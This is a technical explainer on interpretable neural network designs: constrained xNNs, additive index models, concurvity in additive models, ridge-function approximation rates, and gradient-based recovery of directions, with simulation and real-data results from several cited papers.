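Whether two directions are at right angles also depends on the units of the inputs, so standardizing the inputs affects which picture the constraint selects. If we measure the inputs as u₁ = 0.6x₁ and u₂ = 0.8x₂, the perpendicular split of their product uses u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂. In the original units these are 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂, the split that the constraint ruled out before.

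This choice is harmless for parabolas, because all the candidates compute the same function, but not for other curves. For example, by Yuan's theorem, sin(x₁) + exp(x₁ + x₂) has only one possible pair of directions. They are 45 degrees apart, so a model with two perpendicular directions can't represent the function exactly.

### The enhanced xNN

Yang and colleagues built these ideas into an "enhanced" xNN. Its training minimizes

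$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_1\sum_{k,j}|w_{kj}| + \lambda_2\sum_k|\gamma_k| + \lambda_3\sum_k \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_k''(w_k\cdot x_i)^2$$

while keeping the directions perpendicular and of length 1, and every curve hₖ at mean zero and variance one.

The plain xNN uses the same penalties, λ₁ and λ₂, to remove bars and curves, but fixing the length of each direction at 1 changes what λ₁ does. In the plain network, training can lower the λ₁ penalty by shrinking a whole direction and steepening its curve. With the length fixed, training can lower it only by concentrating the weight on fewer inputs. The absolute weights of a unit vector add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if a single input has all the weight, so a strong enough penalty turns the network into an additive model.

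Penalizing the absolute weights helps choose between pictures when more than one has perpendicular directions. For x₁² + x₂², the absolute weights total 2 in the picture with one bar per row and 2.8 in the rotated picture above, so the penalty favors the simpler picture.

The λ₃ term is a roughness penalty. It averages the squared second derivative of each curve over the data, so it discourages wiggles and is zero for a straight line. The plain xNN has no such term, so a flexible subnetwork can fit noise.

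Keeping the directions perpendicular takes a special update, because an ordinary gradient step would change their lengths and angles. Yang and colleagues use the Cayley transform. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the directions and G the gradient of the training objective with respect to W. The update is

$$W_{\text{new}} = \left(I+\tfrac{\tau}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I-\tfrac{\tau}{2}A\right)W, \qquad A = GW^{\top}-WG^{\top}$$

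where τ is the step size. Swapping the rows and columns of A reverses its sign, and for any such matrix the two factors in front of W together make a rotation. Rotating all the directions together leaves the lengths and angles as they were. With two inputs, A has a single free number s, and the update turns the directions by 2·arctan(τs/2), or about 5.7 degrees for s = 1 and the recommended τ of 0.1. For small steps the rotation also lowers the objective, as a gradient step would. The other parameters get ordinary gradient updates.

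### Six simulations

Yang and colleagues tried the enhanced version on the six formulas they had used to compare the plain xNN with an ordinary network. They repeated each experiment ten times and tested on 10,000 new observations. These are the mean squared errors after training on 10,000 observations. The noise alone accounts for 1 of the error.

| Scenario | Formula | Enhanced xNN | Plain xNN | Ordinary network |
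|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four ridge functions, perpendicular directions | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.023 |
| 2 | Three ridge functions, nearly perpendicular | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.011 |
| 3 | A curve applied to x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ | 1.003 | 1.009 | 1.012 |
| 4 | x₁x₂ combined with a square root of x₃ + 1 | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 |
| 5 | A linear part plus a ratio | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.011 |
| 6 | A sine times an exponential | 1.027 | 1.003 | 1.012 |

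Scenario 1 is the best evidence for the constraints. Its formula is

$$2x_1 + 0.2e^{-4x_2} + 3\left(\tfrac{x_3+x_4}{2}\right)^2 + 2.5\sin\!\big(\pi(0.2x_5+0.3x_6+0.5x_7)\big)$$

The two networks predicted equally well, but only the enhanced one recovered the four curves. Yang and colleagues measure a curve's importance by its |γₖ| as a share of the sum over all curves. The true shares are 41.9% for the sine, 28.3% for the exponential, 19.4% for the line and 10.5% for the parabola. The enhanced network's shares were 41.9%, 28.1%, 19.3% and 10.7%. The plain network split the sine in two, and its largest curve had only a 27.8% share.

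Lack of identifiability in Yuan's sense doesn't explain this failure. The formula has one straight line, one parabola and perpendicular directions, so it meets all three conditions and has only one exact picture. The plain network found a slightly different function whose picture looks quite different. Trigonometry shows how close such a function can be:

$$\tfrac12\sin(z+d)+\tfrac12\sin(z-d) = \sin z\,\cos d$$

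If two curves have directions slightly to either side of the true one, d is the small gap between their weighted sums. When d is below 0.2, cos d is at least 0.98, so the pair differs from the single sine by no more than 2%, which noise easily hides. Requiring perpendicular directions prevents this kind of split, because perpendicular directions can't be close together.

Extra curves make such splits possible, so another remedy is to choose the number of curves more carefully. Ruan and Yuan (2010), in *Dimension reduction and parameter estimation for additive index models*, proposed a penalized least-squares method that selects and estimates the model at the same time.

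Scenario 1 was a favorable test because its true directions are perpendicular. Yang and colleagues plotted one of the ten fits. In Scenario 2, the true directions are about six degrees from perpendicular. The enhanced network still found curves close to the true ones, while the plain network mixed a straight-line term into its other curves.

In Scenario 3 the enhanced network learned four parabolas close to the equal-bar splits of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. The factor of 2 in x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ makes the quadratic coefficients (±1/2 and ±1) all different, so requiring perpendicular directions is enough to determine the picture.

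The constraint cost the most accuracy in Scenario 6, where the formula is

$$\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}(-x_1+2x_3+x_4)\big)\cdot e^{(x_2+x_3-x_4)/2}$$

The enhanced network's error above the noise was 0.027, nine times the plain network's 0.003 and more than twice the ordinary network's 0.012. The error was the same with 5,000 observations as with 10,000, which suggests that it came from the restriction to perpendicular directions and not from a shortage of data. The two weighted sums in the formula aren't perpendicular. However, the enhanced network's plot is easier to read, with one sine-like curve in x₁, x₃ and x₄ that has 84% of the total importance. Yang and colleagues concede that exact right angles may be too restrictive and suggest nearly perpendicular directions as a compromise.

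Scenario 5 shows that the enhanced design doesn't guarantee a unique picture either. The plot has two straight lines, one for x₁ and one for x₂, although the theorem allows only one. A single line in x₁ − x₂ would compute the same function. The training procedure doesn't enforce the theorem's conditions on the curves.

### Loan applications

Yang and colleagues tested the models on real data, using about seven million applications made to LendingClub, an American online lender, from 2015 to mid-2018. The lender had approved 1.4 million of them, and the models predicted approval from six variables. An ordinary network reached an AUC of 98.98%, a random forest 98.76%, the enhanced xNN 98.43%, the plain xNN 98.31% and logistic regression 95.53%. The enhanced xNN therefore misranks 1.57% of pairs of approved and declined applications, about 50% more than the ordinary network, which misranks 1.02%.

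Almost all the weight in each direction fell on a single input, so the network had become an additive model. The risk score had 45% of the importance, followed by length of employment with 22%. In the plot, scores around 700 were the most favorable, which is strange if a higher score means a safer borrower. This may reflect who applied more than how the lender decides.

This plot has no arbitrary mixtures of inputs. Knowing the function's value at every combination of inputs would be enough to work out each curve up to a constant. But some combinations of risk score, debt and employment are very rare among applicants, and the function can't be checked where there are no data.

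### Correlated inputs

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. Then f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) is a function of one variable, and the data determine only the sum of the two curves. We can add any curve to f₁ and subtract it from f₂ without changing any prediction on such data. If the inputs are related but not equal, this can still happen approximately. *Concurvity* means that some curve of one input can be written, exactly or nearly, as a sum of curves of the other inputs. It is the nonlinear counterpart of collinearity in linear regression.

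Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrate it with seven inputs, some of which depend on others. The response is

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}$$

and X₅ is itself X₃² plus a little noise. The cube of X₅ is therefore nearly the sixth power of X₃. They trained *neural additive models*, which have one subnetwork per raw input, on two subsets of the inputs. With X₁, X₅ and X₆ the root-mean-square error was 0.528, and with X₁, X₃ and X₆ it was 0.539. The noise alone accounts for 0.5, and the errors varied by about 0.01 between random seeds. One plot has a cubic curve in X₅ and no X₃, while the other has a steeper curve in X₃ and no X₅.

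A user who only wants predictions could use either model. Someone who plans to change X₅ while leaving X₃ alone needs the first, because X₅ has no effect in the second. Comparing the models' errors does little to help them choose.

Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how far such curves can go wrong. They consider a model with two additive parts. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any curve of one input can have with any curve of the other, and let p and q be the root-mean-square errors of the two fitted parts, after centering. The errors can partly cancel in the prediction, but the squared prediction error (above the noise) is at least

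$$p^2 + q^2 - 2\rho pq \;\ge\; (1-\rho^2)\,p^2$$

So the squared error in a curve is at most the squared prediction error divided by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.5, this bound is 1.33 times the squared prediction error, so accurate predictions imply accurate curves. With ρ = 0.99, it is about 50 times as large, so a squared prediction error of 0.005, which would look excellent in the table above, is compatible with a squared error of 0.25 in a curve.

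Pfeuffer and colleagues distinguish this *population concurvity*, where the inputs really are related, from *empirical concurvity*, which comes from flexible curves and small samples. A subnetwork that can fit any set of training points can reproduce another input's contribution even when the two inputs are independent. More data can remove empirical concurvity, but no amount of data will separate the effects of two inputs if one exactly determines the other.

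Perpendicular directions don't solve this problem. Yang and colleagues justify them partly as a way to avoid ambiguity from collinearity and compare them to principal components. But the covariance of two weighted sums of the inputs is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where Σ is the inputs' covariance matrix. Principal components have zero covariance because their directions are eigenvectors of Σ, which perpendicular directions generally aren't. In Scenario 1, the directions for x₁ and x₂ are perpendicular, but the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5.

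### Penalizing correlated curves

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, attack concurvity directly. They add a penalty on the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of inputs:

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i),f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

where p is now the number of inputs. If all these correlations are zero, the contributions can't cancel each other.

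In the simplest test, the response is X₁ and a second input, X₂, is irrelevant. When the two inputs were identical, a neural additive model used both without the penalty but only one with it, and which one depended on the starting weights. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalized model used X₁ more often, but not always.

They also trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on the California Housing data, which relate house prices in small districts to location, income, population and other factors. The penalty raised the error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Without it, the curves for population and number of households largely canceled each other. With it, both were nearly flat, and the estimated importance of most inputs varied less between runs.

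For strongly correlated pairs of inputs, such as longitude and latitude, the importance scores fell into two clusters because some runs relied more on one input and some on the other. Each plot became easier to read, but two analysts could still get plots that lead to different conclusions about which input matters more.

Zhang and colleagues object that curves can be uncorrelated and still closely dependent. Their example is min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with inputs correlated at 0.9. Stronger penalties made the fitted curves less correlated, but the curves were still nonlinearly related and no easier to interpret. Similarly, in one of Siems and colleagues' own tests, the penalty cut the correlation between two contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, yet one was still approximately the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalizing every kind of dependence, not only linear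 correlation.

Penalizing correlation between the curves might make things worse, because the right curves are sometimes correlated. Suppose the response is x₁ + x₂, and the inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The true contributions are x₁ and x₂, so they also have a correlation of 0.9 and incur nearly the full penalty. A model that gives x₁ a slope of 1.9 and ignores x₂ avoids the penalty and still explains 95% of the variance in the response. Its plot is simple and stable, but it nearly doubles the effect of x₁ and leaves out the effect of x₂.

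Pfeuffer and colleagues point out that removing a correlation changes which effect the model estimates. In one of their examples, a network predicts disease from brain scans and the patient's age. Age changes the brain, and some of those changes may raise the risk of disease. If the analyst forces the scan's contribution to be uncorrelated with age, the contribution loses this part of the effect. That may be appropriate for a fairness audit, but a doctor who wants to know what the scan shows about risk would get the wrong curve.

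### Do different methods draw the same curves?

Additive models have no directions to estimate, so they show how much the curves alone can vary. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared a range of algorithms for fitting generalized additive models (GAMs). They found that equally accurate algorithms could learn different and even contradictory models, and that models using only a few inputs can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. An xNN's sparsity penalties could also cause it to miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

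*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) includes a simulation in which one input is a copy of another, shifted at random by 0.1 up or down. The two fitted curves were nearly inverses, so either curve alone would suggest an effect that the other mostly cancels. The paper measures the importance of groups of inputs as well as single ones, which makes sense for a pair like this because the data constrain the pair's combined effect more than the separate effect of each input.

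The most encouraging result comes from Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, who fitted additive models to the California Housing data by four quite different methods, including neural networks and ensembles of one-split decision trees. The methods produced nearly the same curves where data were plentiful, even the complicated curves for latitude and longitude. The curves differed only at extreme values, where a few districts determine the fit. Di Cecco takes this agreement as a sign that the data determine the best additive approximation.

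This seems to conflict with the canceling curves that Siems and colleagues found in the same data. The choice of inputs may explain part of the difference. Siems and colleagues used totals, such as the numbers of bedrooms and households in a district, which all grow with the district's size. Di Cecco used averages, such as rooms per household, which are less correlated with one another. Even so, average rooms and average bedrooms had a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco warns that for such pairs the agreement may come as much from a shared bias toward smooth curves as from the data.

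Agreement between methods is good evidence for a curve if its input isn't strongly related to the other inputs. When two inputs are strongly related, a better check is to move part of one curve into the other by hand and measure how much worse the predictions get.

### Are additive index models interpretable at all?

Yang and colleagues report that statisticians usually regard additive index models as non-interpretable, and cite the standard textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Friedman, who co-wrote that textbook, also invented projection pursuit regression with Stuetzle. In their original report, they wrote that the method "lends itself to graphical interpretation".

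The textbook is pessimistic for good reasons. Each input can appear in every row of the plot, which spreads its effect over many curves, and the rows themselves may not be unique. Yang and colleagues accept this for the unconstrained model and argue that an additive index model is explainable only once it has constraints. The idea is older than neural versions of the model. *Interpretable Projection Pursuit*, a 1989 Stanford thesis, proposed giving up some accuracy for directions with simpler coefficients. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic than the textbook even without sparse or perpendicular directions, and recommend additive index models over boosting, random forests and neural networks when interpretability matters.

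The experiments support the reply of Yang and colleagues on one point. Constraints can turn a misleading plot into a correct one without reducing accuracy, as they did in Scenario 1. The loan data are weaker evidence, because the network fitted to them doesn't mix inputs at all. Its plot is readable because it is an additive model, and nobody disputes that those are easier to read. The textbook's criticism concerns models whose rows mix several inputs, and constraints help less with those. Representing a product of two inputs, for example, still takes two rows that each mix both inputs.

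The constraints are also partly a matter of taste. Right angles depend on the units, sparsity favors few inputs even when the real relationship involves many, and a penalty on correlation can misattribute a real effect. An analyst who reports one constrained plot has made these choices for the reader. Zhang and colleagues prefer to give domain experts a collection of models that fit about equally well, so the experts can see which features of the curves persist and apply what they know about causes. This is practical for additive models with a few inputs. But five xNNs with ten curves each would give the experts fifty curves to compare, and they would first have to work out which ones correspond.

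## How many curves a function needs

A plot with ten rows may show a function completely or miss most of it, depending on how many ridge functions the function needs. Additive models fail on the product x₁x₂ because they never mix their inputs. In the sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), the slope in x₁ is f₁′(x₁), which doesn't change with x₂. The cross-derivative is therefore zero everywhere, while for the product it is 1 everywhere:

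$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\big(f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)\big)=0, \qquad \frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,x_1x_2=1$$

More flexible curves don't help an additive model fit the product. For every additive model, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) equals 0, and for the product it equals 1. The sizes of the model's errors at these four points must therefore add up to at least 1, so the model is off by at least 1/4 at one or more of them.

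Mixing the inputs first removes this limit, because a ridge function that uses both inputs has a nonzero cross-derivative wherever its curve bends. Phan and colleagues worked out what else mixing allows and how many curves it takes. Their *projected neural additive model* has the same form as an xNN, with N inputs and M curves.

### Building polynomials from curves

The 1984 result of Diaconis and Shahshahani already guarantees that enough curves can approximate any continuous function (on a closed, bounded region), but the newer proof also counts the curves. To get within an error ε, it goes through polynomials:

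1. Find a polynomial within ε/2 of the function. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem guarantees that one exists.
2. Rewrite the polynomial exactly as a sum of M ridge functions whose curves are themselves polynomials.
3. Replace each of these curves with a small network that is within ε/(2M) of it.

The second step is the interesting one. Take x₁²x₂, which has degree 3. For any number c,

$$(x_1+cx_2)^3 = x_1^3 + 3c\,x_1^2x_2 + 3c^2x_1x_2^2 + c^3x_2^3$$

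If we pick four different values of c, we can weight the four cubes so that everything except x₁²x₂ cancels. This means solving four linear equations for four weights, which always works if the values of c differ. With 1, −1, 2 and −2 the result is

$$x_1^2x_2 = \tfrac29\left[(x_1+x_2)^3-(x_1-x_2)^3\right] - \tfrac1{36}\left[(x_1+2x_2)^3-(x_1-2x_2)^3\right]$$

The same four directions work for every polynomial of degree 3 in two inputs, with different curves for each polynomial. In general, polynomials of degree P in two inputs need P + 1 directions, and each further input multiplies that number by at most P + 1. So (P + 1)^(N−1) curves are enough for any polynomial of degree P in N inputs.

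This bound is often far too high. Even for x₁²x₂, three curves would do:

$$x_1^2x_2 = \tfrac16(x_1+x_2)^3-\tfrac16(x_1-x_2)^3-\tfrac13x_2^3$$

With ten inputs and degree 2, the bound is 3⁹ = 19,683, but ten curves are always enough, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of quadratic coefficients. For degree 3 it is 262,144. Here Phan and colleagues have a much better bound, the number of coefficients that such a polynomial can have, which is 286. By counting free parameters, they also show that some of these polynomials need at least 21 curves. (The directions are usually not unique, as with the product.)

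### The price of accuracy

Most functions aren't polynomials, so we also need to know how quickly the error falls as we add curves. A classical theorem by Jackson covers functions with s continuous derivatives. The best polynomial of degree P has an error of at most a constant times P^(−s). Degree P costs about P^(N−1) curves, so M curves pay for a degree of about M^(1/(N−1)), and the error is at most

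$$C\,M^{-s/(N-1)}$$

where C doesn't depend on M. Halving this bound takes 2^((N−1)/s) times as many curves. With three inputs and s = 2, that is twice as many, so a plot would grow from 10 rows to 20. With ten inputs it is 2^4.5, or about 23 times as many, and the plot would grow from 10 rows to about 226. Halving the bound again would take about 5,100 rows.

A better choice of directions or curves can't improve this rate. Geuchen, Salanevich and colleagues (2024) proved this in *On best approximation by multivariate ridge functions*, repairing a gap in an earlier proof. For any number M of ridge functions, some function of the given smoothness has an error of at least a constant times M^(−s/(N−1)). They also studied pieces that depend on two weighted sums instead of one, which improves the rate to M^(−s/(N−2)). With ten inputs and s = 2, halving the error then takes 16 times as many pieces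 instead of 23. That is a small reduction for a reader, who would have to look at surfaces instead of curves.

These rates describe the worst function in a very large class. A function that depends on a single weighted sum needs only one curve, however many inputs it has. Phan and colleagues also tested their model on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For 784 inputs and s = 2, halving the bound would multiply the number of curves by a number with 118 digits. Yet the model classified 94.7% of the test images correctly with 8 directions and 98.1% with 64, while the best of their ordinary networks reached 97.1%. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how many curves any particular data set needs, but it does show that smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that a few will be enough.

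The theorems also don't guarantee that training finds a good set of directions. In a simulation of fracture in a brittle ceramic, with three inputs and only 96 samples, a model with three learned directions had about three times the test error of an additive model (3.3 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.1 × 10⁻⁴), although it could have matched the additive model by using each input as its own direction. With 32 directions, the error fell to 0.65 × 10⁻⁴.

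### Functions that suit deeper networks

Some functions need a great many curves but only a small deeper network. Products of many inputs are the simplest family. For three inputs, a sum of four cubes gives the product:

$$x_1x_2x_3 = \tfrac1{24}\left[(x_1+x_2+x_3)^3-(x_1+x_2-x_3)^3-(x_1-x_2+x_3)^3+(x_1-x_2-x_3)^3\right]$$

The same construction uses 2^(n−1) curves to multiply n inputs, or 512 for ten. A deeper network can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one product remains. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, proved that a network with one hidden layer needs 2^n neurons to approximate the product arbitrarily well, while a deep network needs at most 4n. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 neurons compared with at most 40. Their theorem assumes that all neurons share one smooth activation function,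 so these counts don't directly apply to an xNN, which learns each curve freely.

If all ten inputs are positive, their product takes far fewer curves. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so ten logarithmic curves and one exponential curve applied to their total are enough. But this is not a sum of ridge functions, because the exponential curve acts on the output of the other curves.

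*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) constructs a function that depends, approximately, only on the distance of x from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can compute it by squaring each input, adding the squares and applying one curve to the total, and the network's width grows only as a power of the number of inputs d. A sum of ridge functions needs exponentially many terms in d to get below a certain constant error, even if each term's curve is learned freely to suit the function.

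The proof breaks functions into waves. A ridge function changes only along its direction w, so all its waves run along w, and the waves of a sum of K ridge functions run along at most K lines. Weighting by the distribution of the data thickens these lines into tubes. A rapidly oscillating function of distance has waves running equally in all directions, and at high frequencies the K tubes cover at most roughly K·e^(−d) of those directions. The sum therefore cannot capture most of the function unless K is exponentially large in d.

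That function oscillates quickly, and Eldan and Shamir chose the distribution of the inputs to make it hard to approximate. Functions of distance that change more slowly are easier. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) shows that if the function never changes faster than the distance itself, one hidden layer can reach any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons that grows as a power of d, but the power rises steeply as the accuracy improves. High accuracy is also hard to reach for a function that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. According to *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016), one hidden layer can't get its error much below 1/d⁴ without a number of neurons exponential in d.

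*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) extends the comparison to greater depths and proves that each additional layer of max(0, t) neurons can save exponentially many neurons. The construction puts the data exponentially far from the origin. Safran also cites a result by Hsu and colleagues that one hidden layer of polynomial width can reach any fixed accuracy if the inputs are spread evenly over a cube and the function's slope stays below a fixed limit. These exponential savings are therefore less of a concern for an analyst who has ordinary data and can tolerate a moderate error, although polynomial width can still mean far more neurons than anyone would examine.

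### Predicting the signature of a knot

In their main experiment, Phan and colleagues used a data set of 243,746 mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. A team mostly from Google DeepMind had compiled it to look for undiscovered relationships between 17 geometric properties of a knot and its *signature*, an even whole number that ranged from −12 to 14 in these data. They first treated the 14 possible signatures as separate classes. These are the average test accuracies over ten runs:

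| Model | Directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model (no mixing) | 17, one per input | 92.4% |
| Projected model | 8 | 93.6% |
| Projected model | 17 | 95.0% |
| Projected model | 64 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary network | – | 95.8% |

The gain in accuracy comes from learning the directions. With 17 random directions that stayed fixed during training, accuracy was 88.8%, lower than without any mixing.

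Each direction has a separate curve for each of the 14 classes, so eight directions require 112 curves and 64 require 896. The model that matches the ordinary network therefore has too many curves for a person to take in.

The additive model's good result is also a little misleading, because the model computes 14 additive scores and picks the class with the highest, a step that isn't additive. When the models had to predict the signature as a single number, with only one curve per direction, the additive model's accuracy fell to 65.0%, while the ordinary network reached 94.7%. A projected model with just eight curves, few enough to plot on one page, reached 91.5% without penalties and 85.5% with the penalties that make its weights sparse. These results are stronger evidence for mixing.

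Phan and colleagues measure how much each input matters by averaging its absolute weight over all the directions. In the classification task with eight directions, the real part of the meridional translation and the longitudinal translation ranked first and second in all ten runs. Both describe the shape of the space around the knot. The imaginary part of the meridional translation came third in seven runs. Earlier studies had singled out the same three properties. Removing the top input from the trained model cut accuracy from 93.6% to 30.9%, whereas removing the bottom three made almost no difference. Keeping only the top three gave an accuracy of 78.1%.

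The ranking therefore identifies important inputs, but the other 14 inputs account for about 15 percentage points of accuracy. The ranking depends on penalties that keep the curves at similar heights. Without them, an input could have small weights in a direction with a very steep curve. In the single-number task, unpenalized models ranked some unimportant inputs highly.

In one run, the third input was the cusp volume, and accuracy with three inputs was 80.5%. The cusp volume is the product of the longitudinal translation and the imaginary part of the meridional translation. An input that already contains a product probably helps because the model doesn't have to build that product out of curves.

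Neither averaged weights nor any single curve shows whether an input raises or lowers the output. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that one curve alone doesn't directly show what an input contributes, because the curve's horizontal axis is a mixture of inputs. As with an xNN, a reader has to add up the input's effect over all the curves.

### Turning curves into formulas

Since each curve has only one variable, a computer can search for a formula that matches it, a method called *symbolic regression*. Phan and colleagues used PySR, a program that starts with many random expressions, keeps those that fit well, and alters and recombines them. It spent one minute on each curve. Searching for a formula in 17 variables at once would be far harder.

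Reducing a single-number model with eight curves to its three highest-ranked inputs left two curves that contributed. The pruned network had an accuracy of 81.3%, and PySR found formulas that were about as accurate. Using only arithmetic, it found one with 52 constants and an accuracy of 81.2%. When it could also use sines and exponentials, it found one with 34 constants and an accuracy of 81.4%.

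The two formulas describe the same two curves, but one consists of nested squares and the other contains several sines. A reader who saw only the second might look for something periodic in the geometry of knots, even though the sines are there only because they bend in a convenient way.

The DeepMind team had earlier worked out a formula by hand:

$$\text{signature} \approx \frac{\lambda\,a}{2\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

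where λ is the longitudinal translation and a and b are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation. On the same test knots its accuracy was 74.5%. It is less accurate than PySR's formulas, but a mathematician can think about it. One with seven constants, derived from a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which stacks several layers of curves, reached 79.3%.

The handmade formula contains a division, and Phan and colleagues note that their model's additive structure prevents it from approximating division compactly. They use symbolic regression mainly to shrink the model, which they don't present as a tool for recovering exact physical laws. On the fracture data, they replaced a network of roughly a million parameters with polynomials containing 112 constants, and the test error stayed low.

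### Plotting pairs of inputs instead

Another way to handle interactions is to leave the inputs unmixed and plot them in pairs. The team behind the enhanced xNN took this route in their next design. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, add up one curve for each important input and one surface for each important pair:

$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_j h_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The surfaces appear as heatmaps, with an input on each axis and color showing the contribution to the output. Yang and colleagues argue that additive index models do better on mathematically complex functions, but that in real applications, where every raw input has a meaning, the meaning of a weighted combination is usually hard to explain.

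The main difficulty is the number of pairs. D inputs form D(D − 1)/2 pairs (*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, 2026), so the knot data has 136 and fifty inputs have 1,225. GAMI-Net therefore selects pairs in stages. It first fits the single-input curves and drops those that don't improve predictions on held-out data. Then it ranks the pairs by how well small decision trees on each pair predict the remaining errors, and trains surfaces for the top pairs, at most 20 by default. Finally, it retrains the remaining curves and surfaces.

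To save time, GAMI-Net evaluates a pair only if at least one of its inputs has kept a curve of its own. Yang and colleagues found that this rule did not significantly change accuracy in their tests, but it could miss a pure interaction. In the xNN simulation with the term ½x₃x₄, neither input had any effect on average, so GAMI-Net would probably drop both curves and never evaluate the pair.

Even when the selection works, it can leave many plots to read. For hourly bicycle rentals, the model kept 9 curves and all 20 heatmaps. The most important curve, for the hour of the day, peaks at about 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and one of the more important heatmaps combines the hour with whether it is a working day. Those two plots are easy to understand, but the other heatmaps take more effort.

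Which kind of plot is shorter depends on the function. These are the exact pictures of four simple ones, with inputs that are independent and centered at zero (except in the ratio, where x₂ has to stay positive):

| Function | Ridge functions | Raw inputs and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2 curves | 1 heatmap |
| (x₁ + … + x₁₀)² | 1 curve | 10 curves and 45 heatmaps |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 4 curves | impossible |
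| x₁/x₂ | impossible with finitely many | 1 heatmap |

Phan and colleagues similarly consider models with explicit pairs easier to interpret when a few simple interactions between raw inputs dominate. They prefer learned directions when interactions involve three or more inputs, when many inputs act through a few sums, or when nobody knows in advance what to expect. For x₁x₂x₃, though, the four cubic curves are exact but hard to read, and it would be more useful to state that the model multiplies three inputs.

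### Separating single effects from interactions

The AxNN of Chen and colleagues combines the two approaches. It first fits an additive model to capture each input's *main effect*, the effect it has by itself, and then trains xNNs on what the additive model leaves unexplained. Because the xNNs can mix any number of inputs, they can capture interactions among more than two.

A main effect in this sense isn't always a separate term of the formula. Suppose the function is x₁²x₂² and both inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the average of each square is 1/3. Then

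$$x_1^2x_2^2 = \tfrac13x_1^2+\tfrac13x_2^2-\tfrac19+\left(x_1^2-\tfrac13\right)\left(x_2^2-\tfrac13\right)$$

The additive stage fits the two parabolas, and only the last term counts as interaction. If the inputs ranged from −2 to 2, the average square would be 4/3 and both parabolas would be four times as steep, although the formula would be the same. GAMI-Net separates main effects from interactions in a similar way, by penalizing overlap between a surface and the curves of its two inputs. In both designs, the main effects are useful for describing the average case in these data, but they don't reveal the formula's terms.

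The separation works well when the effects of single inputs account for most of the prediction. On mortgage defaults, the AxNN produced main-effect curves that rise with the loan-to-value ratio and fall with the borrower's credit score, as a lender would expect. A contour plot of the interaction between the two shows that borrowers with high credit scores are more sensitive to the loan-to-value ratio. An xNN alone would need several rows to show the same finding, each with a different mixture of the two inputs.

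The AxNN identifies interactions less reliably when many of them overlap. Chen and colleagues tested it on four formulas with ten inputs each. It found nearly all the main effects and the strongest interactions, but in one formula it missed two weak pairwise interactions. In another, x₄, x₅ and x₆ interact, and so do x₅, x₆ and x₇, but the AxNN reported a single interaction among all four inputs. The AxNN ignores weights below a threshold that the analyst chooses after training. A higher threshold would have made x₄, x₅ and x₆ appear as a group of three, so the reported interactions depend partly on that choice.

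## Recovering directions from a trained network's gradients

An xNN's layout makes its curves visible. Most networks are laid out differently, but the functions they learn may still depend mainly on a few weighted sums of the inputs. The gradient ∇f(x), which lists the slope of the output with respect to each input at the point x, can reveal those sums. Training software can compute the gradient about as fast as the output itself.

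### From gradients to a plot

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of inputs and compute the gradient at each one.
2. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix, and average these matrices. The average estimates the *gradient outer product*, C = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ].
3. Compute the eigenvectors of C and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first.
4. Take the leading eigenvector v and plot the output f(x) against v·x, with one dot for each sampled input.

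The result is a *summary plot*. If the dots form a thin line, that line is the curve, and together with a bar chart of v it describes the ridge function. A network always gives the same output for the same input, so all vertical scatter comes from directions that the plot leaves out, not from noise.

To see why this works, take a single ridge function g(w·x). Its gradient is g′(w·x)w, which always lies along w, so one nonzero gradient is enough to find the direction. For a sum of K ridge functions the gradient is

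$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k'(w_k\cdot x)\, w_k$$

Every gradient is a weighted sum of the same K directions. If a vector v is perpendicular to all of them, the output doesn't change along v, and Cv = 0. The eigenvectors of C with nonzero eigenvalues therefore lie in the *span* of the directions, the set of all their weighted sums. For a network with 50 inputs that computes a sum of 3 ridge functions, C has at most 3 nonzero eigenvalues.

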